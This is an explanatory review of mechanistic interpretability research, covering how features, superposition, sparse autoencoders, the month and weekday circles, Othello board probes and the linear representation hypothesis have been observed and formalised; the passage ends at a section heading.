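# Theory and experiment in mechanistic interpretability: discoveries inside neural networks and the attempts to explain them

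## What a feature is, and what a theory of one would have to supply

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine the numbers inside a trained neural network to try to explain how it computes its outputs. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with adjustable constants, called weights. Training adjusts the weights little by little over a very large number of examples until the outputs are right. Engineers choose the layout of the network, the data and the rule for adjusting the weights, but nobody writes the procedure that the finished network follows, so researchers have to look for it inside the network.

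Interpretability researchers have found that language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, represent some concepts as fixed directions in a high-dimensional space and the names of the months as points around a circle, and do some additions in a way much like turning dials. They found most of these structures before anyone could define them precisely, explain why training produces them, or show that the tools used to find them were reliable.

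### The parts of a network and the words for them

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It processes the tokens in a series of *layers*, each of which works on the output of the one before. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has twelve layers. For each token, a layer produces a list of numbers called an *activation*. In GPT-2 small this list has 768 numbers, so each activation is a point in a 768-dimensional space. The activations at the words "March" and "April", for example, are two points in this space. Activations can lie close together, along a line or on a curve.

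Most current language models are transformers, whose layers have two parts. *Attention heads* carry information from one position in the text to another: in "Anna lost her keys", a head working at "her" may fetch something from "Anna". A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the activation at each position separately, and each of the numbers inside it is a *neuron*. Both parts add their results to a running total, the *residual stream*. In their survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer L as

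h_L = h_0 + (A_1 + M_1) + (A_2 + M_2) + … + (A_L + M_L),

where h_0 encodes the input and A_k and M_k are the contributions of the attention heads and the MLP in layer k. What an early layer writes about "March" therefore stays available to later layers, unless one of them cancels it.

A *direction* is a fixed vector in activation space. How far an activation extends along it might track, for example, how favourable a film review is. A *feature*, in the loose sense that most of the field uses, is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "this text is in French". The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent features as directions.

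Researchers often use a *linear probe* to look for a feature they already have in mind. The probe is a linear function fitted to activations to predict a property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but testing whether the network uses it requires an *intervention*, a deliberate change to an internal signal. For example, researchers can replace the activation at "January" in the prompt "Four months from January is" with the activation at "March" and see whether the answer changes from May to July. *Steering* is intervention with a practical aim, usually done by adding a direction to the activations. Adding one such direction makes a chat model refuse more requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse fewer, though Barez and colleagues caution that it may be only one of several ways the model represents refusal.

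Features are hard to find by examining single neurons because many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that one neuron might respond strongly to unrelated things such as French text and baseball scores. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. For example, two features can share a single number if one pushes it up and the other pushes it down. The overlap causes interference, because a reading of one feature picks up traces of the others. Barez and colleagues note that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, since polysemantic neurons can arise in other ways.

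A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network trained to undo the overlap. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from only a few of them. For example, one direction might be active only where the text mentions March. A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour, such as a pair of attention heads that together continue a phrase the text has already used.

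### A circle of months, and what it leaves open

The month circle shows how much a discovery can leave unsettled. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) reported in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that the activations for month names in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B lie in calendar order around a circle.

The "month circle" could mean three things, and it lacks a *definition* until someone chooses one, because evidence for one is not evidence for the next. It could be twelve points that happen to form a ring. It could be a continuous ring, on which a point between March and April stands for the end of March. Or it could be a mechanism that the model uses to answer calendar questions by rotating around the ring.

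Engels and colleagues offered a definition for the narrower question of whether the circle is one feature or two. They define a feature as a function from some set of inputs to a vector of numbers. A feature with several dimensions is reducible if some rotation and shift of its axes splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude split in the first way, and breeds of dog with one axis per breed split in the second. A circle splits in neither way. A point at its far right must have a height near zero, so one coordinate always carries information about the other, however the axes are turned. Real activations never meet such a condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no test with two scores. They concede that the definition is purely statistical and makes no reference to what the model does with the feature.

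Later work has addressed that question, and its results count against a continuous circle. The days of the week form a similar ring, and Engels and colleagues had seen phrases like "very early on Monday" shift the activation towards Sunday, as one would expect if the ring were continuous. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and "very rainy" moved it about as much as a time of day did. Pushing the activation part of the way towards the next day barely changed the hour the model predicted. Ordinary web text did not fill the gaps between the days either, and overall the weekday ring behaves like seven separate points.

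Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that when Llama-3.1-8B has to name the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 with the same machinery it uses for ordinary sums, gets 14, and then converts 14 into February. When they moved the internal result of the plain prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered February about as reliably as it answers such questions without intervention. The circle is present at the word "August", but the model does not add by moving around it like a dial. This is compatible with Engels and colleagues' earlier finding that moving the point on the circle changes models' answers, because a different starting month changes the answer whatever method of addition follows.

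Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, propose a scale of six claims that makes such disagreements easier to locate. The lowest is that some decoder extracts the feature from the activation better than a guess made without the activation. The second is that a stated class of decoders reads the feature to a stated accuracy. The third is that the underlying directions can be recovered, and the fourth is that replacing the activation with its reconstruction leaves behaviour unchanged. The fifth is that an intervention moves behaviour along the claimed route, and the sixth is that the account predicts results it was not fitted to. Feucht and colleagues dispute the claimed route for the month circle, but not that the circle can be read from the activations.

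A theory of a feature would have to explain why the network has it. Suppose everyone agrees that a model represents the months as twelve points in a ring. Nothing in the training rule specifies a ring, so it must have some other cause. One candidate is usefulness. If months lie on a circle, adding months is just rotation, and small networks trained only on clock-style arithmetic do develop circular layouts. But GPT-2 has the month circle and solved only 10 of 144 month problems in tests by Engels and colleagues, so the circle cannot depend on skill at month arithmetic. The other candidate is the training text. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives the circle from how often month names appear near one another. If the text is responsible, the same shape should appear for any concept with similar statistics,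 including in models that never do arithmetic with it.

**Would the method have found these features if no one had already seen them?** Engels and colleagues trained or borrowed sparse autoencoders and grouped dictionary directions that pointed in similar ways. They then ranked 1,000 such groups from GPT-2 by combining two scores for how hard each group was to split into simpler features. The groups for days, months and years, which they had already spotted by eye, came 9th, 28th and 15th. When they combined the two scores differently, the months fell to 105th. They do not know why the search produced so few other interpretable shapes. They may have failed to recognise some, most may have more than two dimensions, the grouping may be too weak, or there may not be many to find. The method did recover features that they had planted in artificial data, which is some reassurance.

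The discovery comes without a guarantee that the method finds a structure when one exists and finds nothing when none does. It could miss a real ring or show one where none exists. Plots of the month circle rely on principal component analysis, which picks out the axes along which data vary most, and Engels and colleagues chose to display the axes that showed the ring most clearly. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, warn neuroscientists that the simple patterns such methods display can mislead. *Context Is King* (2026) replaces inspection by eye with a significance test, and rings of this kind pass it.

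There is little reason to doubt that the months form a ring. Several groups have found it by different methods, and the calendar gives the correct order in advance, which makes the result easy to check. For most concepts without such a known order, nobody can say beforehand what the plot should look like, so confidence in the result depends entirely on the reliability of the method. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists the lack of solid theoretical foundations for methods that split networks into parts among the field's unsolved problems.

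### What makes an account formal

A formal account has explicit assumptions, a derivation from them, and a prediction that a measurement could contradict. The claim "the model has a month feature" has none of these, and it is hard to think of an observation that would refute it.

Shi and colleagues work through an example small enough to follow in full. Two features are each either on (1) or off (0). Each is on with probability p, independently of the other, and the network has only one number in which to store both. It stores the difference, h = f₁ − f₂. To read the features back, take a positive h to mean that the first is on and a negative h to mean that the second is. The reading fails only when both are on at once, because then h is 0 and both look absent, and this happens with probability p². The usual measure of quality, R², is 1 for a perfect reading and 0 for a constant guess at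 the average. Since the variance of each feature is p(1 − p),

R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p).

If each feature is on one time in a hundred, R² is about 0.99, so one dimension holds two features almost perfectly when they are rare. The best linear readout reaches an R² of exactly one half, however rare the features are.

The last result is the useful one in practice, because it means that a linear probe can do badly on a feature that is almost completely recoverable, so a poor probe score does not prove that the feature is absent. The result assumes that features are independent, and the formula would fail for features that tend to occur together.

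Karkada and colleagues' work on months has the same structure on a larger scale. They assume that how often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them, prove that simple word-embedding models trained on such text must place the months on a loop, and compare the predicted shape with those measured in real models. The proof covers only the simple models, so the evidence for large language models is that their measured shapes match the prediction.

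### An object with nothing hidden

A biologist cannot record every reaction in a cell, and an astronomer cannot rerun a supernova. Interpretability researchers don't face these limits, which is why Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the field a "strange science." Anyone with a network's weights can read every one of them, record every activation exactly, repeat any experiment with the same result and alter the network at any point. For the strongest commercial models, only the companies that built them have this access, which is partly why so much of this research uses smaller open models. The training process is just as open to inspection. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that the difficulty comes from complexity, because the ingredients are all known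 but interact in too many ways to follow.

So researchers lack an explanation. More recordings of month activations would not settle whether the circle is a dial. Someone has to work out what would differ if it were, as Feucht and colleagues did, and then check. Features are also not listed in the weights file. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare them to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could look for them. Their definition of mechanistic interpretability includes falsifiability.

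Researchers do not agree on what a feature is. Barez and colleagues define it as a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and causally affects it, which is stricter than the statistical definition in Engels and colleagues. The glossary of *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) allows a feature to be any component that meaningfully represents a model's internals in a way a human can understand. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that the word can refer to single neurons, directions or parts of circuits, among other things, and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

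Some of the confusion can be avoided by separating two uses of "feature". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that the word sometimes means the thing inside the network and sometimes the thing in the world that it stands for. Philosophers call these the *vehicle* and the *content*. In the running example, the point on the circle is the vehicle and the month is the content. Which properties of text a model keeps track of is a question about content, and what form it keeps them in is a question about vehicles.

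Separating the two senses does not formally define either. Deep learning theory has a precise notion of feature learning, which concerns how the network's response to small weight changes shifts during training. But *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) points out that this notion is hard to interpret, while the interpretable ones generally lack precise mathematical form. Simon and colleagues observe that the field also lacks a shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Their paper lists ten open directions that they expect a theory of deep learning to resolve within a decade, and the fourth is how to formally define the features that neural networks learn.

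## What observation of trained models found before there was an explanation

Researchers have been reporting unexplained regularities inside trained networks since at least 2013. Most of those networks are long out of date, but a theory of features still has to explain the regularities found in them.

### Word arithmetic

*Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013) reported the regularity in word vectors that made the subject famous. The vectors came from a recurrent network, an older type of language model that reads one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. The network had learned one vector for each word in its vocabulary from 320 million words of broadcast news. The difference between the vectors for a singular noun and its plural was nearly the same for different nouns, so apple − apples was close to car − cars. The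 difference between man and woman was also close to the difference between king and queen, so king − man + woman was very near queen.

They turned this into a test. For a question of the form "a is to b as c is to what?", compute

y = x_b − x_a + x_c

and answer with the word whose vector points most nearly in the direction of y. On 8,000 grammatical questions, such as "good is to better as rough is to what?", the largest vectors gave the right answer 39.6% of the time. Guessing gets a small fraction of one percent, and vectors from latent semantic analysis, an older method built on word counts, never got past 16.5%. So the offsets were real, although the method still failed on three questions out of five.

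Later word vectors did better on a standard set of analogy questions. GloVe, a method from 2014, scored 71.7% in its original study, though *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) gives the figure as 75%. In *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016) trained GloVe on their own text and got 80.4%, but doubted that the test was broad enough. It covers only 15 relations, and more than half of its questions about meaning concern capitals and their countries. They wrote 99,200 questions covering 40 relations, and the same GloVe model scored 28.5% on them.

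Accuracy varied widely between relations. Gladkova and colleagues found that a count-based model scored 79% on capitals and 71% on regular plurals, but 0% on matching an animal to its shelter, such as fox to den. A typical error was to complete "cherry is to red as potato is to" with "potatoes", which suggests that adding the offset barely moved the vector from its starting word. The researchers could not say whether the vectors lacked the missing relations or whether subtraction was the wrong way to extract them.

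### A board that nobody described to the network

A board game gives researchers an independent record of what the network ought to contain, which word vectors did not. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random legal games. Each game was a list of squares such as C4 or H6, with no mention of a board, colours or rules. The trained network's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memory cannot explain this, because a network that had never seen games beginning with one of the four possible opening moves still erred only 0.02% of the time.

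They then fitted probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the activations. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the roughly 27% they got wrong on a randomly initialised network. Probes with one extra nonlinear layer got as few as 1.7% wrong on the trained network, but did little better than linear probes on the random one. Li and colleagues concluded that the activations encoded the board state, but not in a simple linear form.

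In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same network but trained linear probes to distinguish "mine", a disc belonging to the player about to move, from "yours", instead of black from white. The table gives the percentage of squares each probe classified correctly at six of the eight layers, numbered from 0.

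| Probe | Layer 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 62.2 | 74.8 | 74.9 | 75.0 | 74.8 | 74.4 |
| Nonlinear: black, white, empty | 63.4 | 88.6 | 93.3 | 97.5 | 98.7 | 98.3 |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 90.9 | 94.8 | 97.2 | 99.0 | 99.6 | 99.5 |

The choice of labels matters because a disc's colour depends on the product of two quantities, and a linear probe can add them in any proportion but cannot multiply them. Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player to move ("mine") and −1 for an opponent's disc ("yours"), and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black exactly when m × t = +1. If the network stores m and t as two directions, a linear probe cannot recover colour. It can still identify empty squares, which make up about 53% of the board on average. A probe that read all of those correctly and guessed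 at random between black and white on the rest would score about 76%, close to the accuracy the black-and-white probe reached.

The activations were identical in both studies, and the representation looked nonlinear or linear only because of which feature the experimenters chose. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions", and they illustrate it with gravity, which depends on the square of the distance between two objects. A neuron that held this squared distance would represent distance nonlinearly and distance squared linearly. So a failed linear probe is evidence against one description of the network's contents, and researchers may still find a better one.

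Both groups also changed the activations to test whether the predicted moves would change accordingly. Nanda and colleagues used the simpler method, adding the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction for one square at each layer. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 test positions, the average number of wrong moves fell from 2.72 without the intervention to 0.10 when they flipped a disc, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased one. Changing too few layers had little effect, possibly because later layers could still use information about the unaltered board from earlier ones.

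This establishes that the network's output responds to the board directions, but it is less clear whether the network relies on them in ordinary play. If the network worked out legal moves from the board, the whole board should become readable at an earlier layer than the correct moves. In the same experiments, from about move 30, the midpoint of a game, the correct moves often became readable first. Few squares are empty by then, and a larger share of them are legal, so the network may be able to predict moves without using the whole board. Yet altering the board representation in these late positions still changed the predictions as intended, with 0.11 errors against 1.99. An intervention can therefore change the predictions through a representation the network did not need, and Nanda and colleagues suspect that several circuits run in parallel.

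*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that linear probes could identify discs as "mine" or "yours" from the activations of Othello networks with 90.8 to 99.5% accuracy, and that the probes worked even in a network with a single layer.

### The Golden Gate Bridge

Nobody has a list of the features in ordinary language, so researchers cannot train a probe for each one. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The resulting three dictionaries had roughly 1, 4 and 34 million directions. Training rewarded accurate reconstruction of the activation and penalized each active entry in proportion to its strength, so on average fewer than 300 entries were active at a time.

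One entry in the largest dictionary responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and more weakly to similar bridges and other tourist attractions. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the dictionary was built from text alone. To check this interpretation, Templeton and colleagues had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 examples against a written scale, and the examples with strong activations all fitted the description. Raising the entry's activation also made Sonnet write more about the bridge.

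This is good evidence that the direction exists at that layer of that model and can affect what it writes, but weaker evidence about features in general. Templeton and colleagues chose the bridge because it was easy to interpret, and they say that their showcase examples do not represent the dictionary as a whole. The three dictionaries left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and about 65% of the entries in the largest one were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The method also assumes that features are directions and will return directions whatever the model contains, so finding them cannot confirm the assumption.

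Steering is also limited as evidence, because a striking example may not be typical. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering in Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. He built each steering vector from the differences between activations on examples that showed a behaviour and examples that did not. The vectors worked on average, but their effect varied in size between inputs, and for many behaviours steering was unreliable. It worked better where the individual activation differences pointed in similar directions. Braun suggests that steering fails where a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

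### Maps and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark looked for quantities instead of categories. They ran the names of places, events and creative works through Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and saved the activation at the last token of each name. They then fitted a linear probe by ridge regression, which chooses weights W to minimise

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖².

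Here A holds the activations and Y the true dates or the latitudes and longitudes. The λ term keeps the weights small, because a probe with thousands of free weights can otherwise fit its training examples by accident. Linear probes could read both dates and coordinates, and Lee and colleagues note that the accuracy stopped improving about halfway through the network. In *More than Correlation* (2023), linear probes also recovered the positions of cities in the US, the UK, China and Japan from DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, so the map is not unique to the Llama family. Observation can show that models share a structure only through repetition like this, because a result from one model is weak evidence about another.

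A linear probe can recover dates accurately even if the model does not represent them along a straight line. If the activation for a date t were the point (t, t²), for example, the points would lie on a parabola, and a probe that read off the first coordinate would still recover every date perfectly. Something similar seems to happen in practice. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026), Modell took 29,503 songs, books and films released between 1950 and 2020 from Gurnee and Tegmark's data and fitted a probe that can trace curves. At layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, the release dates lay along a curve.

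### Circles, helices and ripples

The evidence against "features are directions" also came from observing trained models. Engels and colleagues found circles of days and months in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and a circle of twentieth-century years in GPT-2. A single direction cannot represent a circle, because two different points on the circle can have the same position along that direction. On the axis from January to July, for example, April and October fall at the same place. The full shape is closer to a cone, since how strongly the activation expresses the concept varies along a third axis. Engels and colleagues reject only the claim that every feature has one dimension. They still regard each circle as linear in the sense that it lies in a flat plane.

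Numbers turned out to be more complicated still. Lee and colleagues list a result by Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), who found that GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B lay out the numbers in two-digit additions along a spiral, or helix. A simple helix for the number a has the coordinates

(a, cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10)).

The first coordinate grows with the size of the number, and the other two trace a circle that repeats every ten numbers. So 27 sits directly above 17, while 17 and 18 are neighbours. A probe along the axis would recover every number correctly but miss the circular part, which groups numbers by their last digit.

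In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, which requires tracking how much of the line it has used. The model's representations of these positions lie along a rippled curve that bends back and forth through several dimensions. Karkada and colleagues group this curve with the similar one formed by years of history, and describe the model as using the geometry to count up and down.

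A 2024 study by Csordás and others found that a recurrent network stored a token's position in concentric shells. Lee and colleagues count eleven papers with examples that support the linear representation hypothesis and six with counterexamples. They also report that in GPT-J and OLMo 7B, researchers found linear representations for pairs that often occur together in text, such as country and capital, but not for rarer pairings, such as company and chief executive. Which of these findings refutes the hypothesis depends on how strongly one states it.

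### Whether the model uses the shape

A model's representations can form a shape that the model doesn't use. Engels and colleagues describe an example from GPT-2, in which Hanna and others (2024) found that the numbers from 0 to 100 formed a U. The U appeared only with particular prompts, and interventions showed that it played no causal role.

The circles fared better. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems such as "Two days from Monday is". They changed the activation at "Monday" by moving its point on the circle to another day and replacing everything else with its average over all the prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. So the circle carries nearly all the information about the day that the later layers need, but the experiment doesn't show how those layers use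 it. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B adds months as ordinary numbers, using waves that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps. Rotation around the calendar would need a wave that repeats every 12.

The result of an intervention also depends on where in the network it is made. Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) had moved activations around the weekday ring near the end of the network and seen the output change smoothly, which looked like evidence for a continuous ring. Gupta and colleagues repeated this in Llama-3.1-8B at layer 2, so that most of the network still processed the altered activation. The output then hardly changed near each weekday and changed quickly in between. They also tried sentences that hedge between days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." The activation stayed in line with one of the two days, rather than sitting between them as one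 might expect on a continuous ring, and moved inwards. When the sentence favoured neither day, the radius was 21 to 27% smaller.

Gupta and colleagues treat this as provisional. Low sensitivity to small pushes may not be a reliable sign of a state that the network uses, and part of the staircase comes from the output scores of the weekday names. Weekdays are also discrete, and a concept that varies smoothly, such as colour, might fill its ring. They left testing that for later work.

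## Turning the linear representation hypothesis into a claim that can be false

Researchers disagree about whether a circle or a helix refutes the linear representation hypothesis partly because they were using the hypothesis long before anyone defined it precisely. A 1976 psychology paper used the phrase for the idea that people picture numbers along a line, but its current sense comes from a 2022 paper by researchers at Anthropic. Lee and colleagues searched Google Scholar for the term and found 2 new papers using it in 2022, 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025.

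Lee and colleagues then sorted a selection of papers by how they used the hypothesis. Close to forty used it to justify a method, such as fitting linear probes, training sparse autoencoders or steering. Only two tested it statistically. The justification is often weaker than it looks, because the evidence usually concerns a different feature, layer or model. Finding a linear direction for film-review sentiment in the middle layers of GPT-2 gives little reason to expect one for dishonesty in the late layers of Llama.

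### Some features, or all of them

*The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) separates two versions of the hypothesis. In the weak version, networks represent some or many of their features as directions, and in the strong version, all or nearly all of them. Smith thought the weak version was well supported and the strong one was probably false.

He also separated both from the assumption that each direction means one thing a person could understand. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and a network might store such a counter along a direction even though it corresponds to nothing in the text. His main argument against the strong version comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess program may always move its knights correctly without storing the rule for knights anywhere, because the rule is implicit in how all its parts respond together. If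 neural networks work the same way, a complete list of directions would still leave out some of what they have learned. In a later review of the post, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident that the strong version was wrong.

The strong version of the hypothesis is at least falsifiable. The circular representation of the months is evidence against it, although a defender can still call the circle two linear features or loosen the definition of "feature" until the circle fits.

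The weak version says only that some features are directions. The Othello board already shows this, and no number of circular features can make it false. The weak version also doesn't help predict whether the next feature will be a direction. Lee and colleagues point out that even one label can cover different things. One study of "gender" looked at pairs like king and queen, and another looked at biased sentences about nurses. Companies also replace their models every few months, so evidence from one model may not apply to the next.

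### Three definitions and the geometry they need

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, gave the hypothesis its first widely cited mathematical form. A language model turns the text so far, x, into a final activation λ(x). It also holds one vector γ(y) for each word y in its vocabulary, called an unembedding vector. The probability that y comes next is

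P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′)),

where the sum runs over every word y′ in the vocabulary. So a word becomes likely when its vector points the same way as the activation.

Park and colleagues define a concept as something that can change while everything else stays fixed, such as the gender of a noun, and they specify it by pairs of words such as king and queen or man and woman. "Gender is represented linearly" can then mean that differences such as queen − king and woman − man all point in the same direction (the subspace definition). It can mean that a linear probe on the activation predicts whether the next word will be male or female (measurement). Or it can mean that adding a fixed vector to the activation makes the next word female without changing, say, its language (intervention).

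The step from the subspace definition to measurement takes one line. The sum in the formula cancels when one probability is divided by another, so

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)).

If every such difference is a positive multiple of one vector γ_W, then a probe along γ_W gives the log-odds for every pair, up to a scale factor that depends on the pair. To intervene on the concept W, Park and colleagues need a vector λ_W that has a positive dot product with γ_W and a dot product of zero with the vector for every concept that can vary independently of W. Adding λ_W to the activation then raises the probability of "queen" relative to "king" without changing the probability of "King" relative to "king".

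The vectors γ_W and λ_W represent the same concept, but γ_W is in the space of word vectors and λ_W is in the space of context vectors. Matching them requires an inner product, which defines lengths and angles, and training does not determine one. For example, the word directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular. If we multiply the first coordinate of every word vector by 10 and divide the first coordinate of every context vector by 10, every product of a context with a word stays the same, so the model makes the same predictions. But the two directions become (10, 1) and (10, −1), which are about 11 degrees apart. Whether two concepts are perpendicular therefore depends on the choice of inner product, which the model's predictions do not determine.

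Park and colleagues choose the inner product so that concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and English-versus-French, come out perpendicular. They call it the causal inner product, and prove that it turns γ_W into λ_W, which unifies the three definitions. In practice they use

⟨u, v⟩ = u·C⁻¹v,

where C is the covariance of the word vectors over the vocabulary. This rests on the assumption that a random word's gender tells you little about its language, and similarly for other independent concepts. Even then the theory leaves as many free numbers as there are dimensions, and they set them all to 1 because they had no principle for choosing.

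They tested this on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts, 22 of them from the analogy questions of Gladkova and colleagues. For each concept, they checked whether the difference within one pair of words lined up with the average difference of the other pairs. For 26 concepts, the alignment was much stronger than it was for differences between random words. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. The French-to-Spanish direction also distinguished French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones, which the gender direction could not do. When they moved the activation for "Long live the" far enough along the gender vector, the five most likely next words became "queen", "Queen", "lady", "woman" and "women".

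The evidence about angles is much less convincing. Golechha, Bushnaq and Nandi (2024), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, found the perpendicular directions practically everywhere, including where they should not be. Two random vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions are already nearly perpendicular, and Lee and colleagues add that multiplying by C⁻¹ can also produce the effect between random vectors. The probing and steering results do not depend on the evidence about angles.

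Yao, Li and Liu (2026) take the problem of coordinates further in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. Suppose we rewrite a layer's activations so that the first coordinate is ten times larger. A steering vector's first entry must then be multiplied by ten to keep the same effect, while a probe's must be divided by ten to keep the same reading. Although both are lists of numbers of the same length, they are different kinds of object, and a high cosine similarity between them in one set of coordinates can vanish in another.

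Their example is a study of refusal by Arditi and others, who used the same vector in two ways. They added it to activations, where its length matters, and they removed the activations' component along it, where only the line it spans matters. Yao and colleagues accept both operations but deny that success with them is automatically evidence for a single "refusal direction". They also note that none of the common versions of the hypothesis needs angles or lengths, although much of the usual evidence consists of angles and lengths.

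### Why the theorems stop at the last layer

Park and colleagues show how the definitions connect, but not why queen − king should be parallel to woman − man. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) offer a reason in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*. In their simplified model of language, a set of yes-or-no concepts underlies every text. Each word determines the values of all the concepts, while a context determines only some. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word is royal but not its gender.

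Jiang and colleagues prove that if the odds of male versus female are the same in every context that leaves gender open, and the model has learned those odds, then the difference vectors must be parallel, apart from a component that the theorem ignores. This holds when concepts are independent, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption for real text.

Their other result concerns contexts that do determine gender. In a context that calls for a female word, the log-odds of "queen" over "king" must be as high as possible, and in one that calls for a male word, as low as possible. The same is true of "woman" over "man". Each difference vector must therefore solve the same classification problem, and gradient descent, the usual training rule, is known to converge to the same direction each time for such a problem. The proof holds the context vectors fixed and uses a simplified loss, so it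 covers only part of training. In simulations, parallel differences appeared even when the concepts had random dependencies on one another.

Both sets of theorems start from the formula for P(y | x), which multiplies the word vectors by the activation after the last layer. An activation halfway up the network still has to pass through many nonlinear layers, so the log-odds of "queen" over "king" are not a simple product of that activation and the word vectors. Park and colleagues state that they do not address intermediate layers. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extended the definitions to concepts with no natural opposite, such as "is an animal", but Lee and colleagues point out that the limit to the last layer remains.

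This fits poorly with experiments, which usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. In one study of traits such as refusal and truthfulness, probing and steering worked best at layer 15 of 28, while several of the known nonlinear representations come from the last layer. Nobody has a good explanation, and Lee and colleagues list it as an open problem.

Algebra alone can link the definitions at any layer. If we measure a feature by the dot product of the activation with a vector v, adding αv to the activation raises the measurement by α‖v‖². This holds for any vector, even a random one, because it follows from how we defined the measurement, so it doesn't show whether the model's output changes.

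### A version that can fail

Lee and colleagues conclude that "is the linear representation hypothesis true?" is not a well-defined question. Their replacement makes a researcher fix the model M, the location l in the network, the feature f and the distribution D of inputs before testing anything. The researcher also has to choose a loss that counts errors and a tolerance ε. The feature is linearly represented at that place if there are weights W and a constant b such that

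average loss of (W·activation + b), compared with the true value of f, ≤ ε,

where the average runs over inputs from D.

In the Othello example, M is the network, l is its layer 4, D is random legal games, and ε is an error rate of 2%. The claim passes if the feature is whether a square is "mine", "yours" or empty, because Nanda and colleagues' probe got only 1% of squares wrong. It fails if the feature is whether the square is black, white or empty, since the best linear probe got 25% wrong. Each result applies only to the feature tested and to layer 4.

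This covers only the formation of a representation. Lee and colleagues define its use separately. A representation counts as used if replacing the activation with an altered one changes the output as the altered feature implies.

Unless ε is chosen carefully, a probe that ignores the activation can satisfy the definition. If a feature is present in one input out of a hundred, a probe with all its weights at zero that always answers "absent" is wrong 1% of the time and passes a 2% tolerance. The lowest step in Shi and colleagues' scale of claims guards against this by requiring a decoder to beat a guess made without the activation.

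If the claim is false for a particular model, layer and feature, the measurements in papers that assumed it for that case are still valid, but part of the reason for using a linear method no longer holds.

### Representing a feature and reading it

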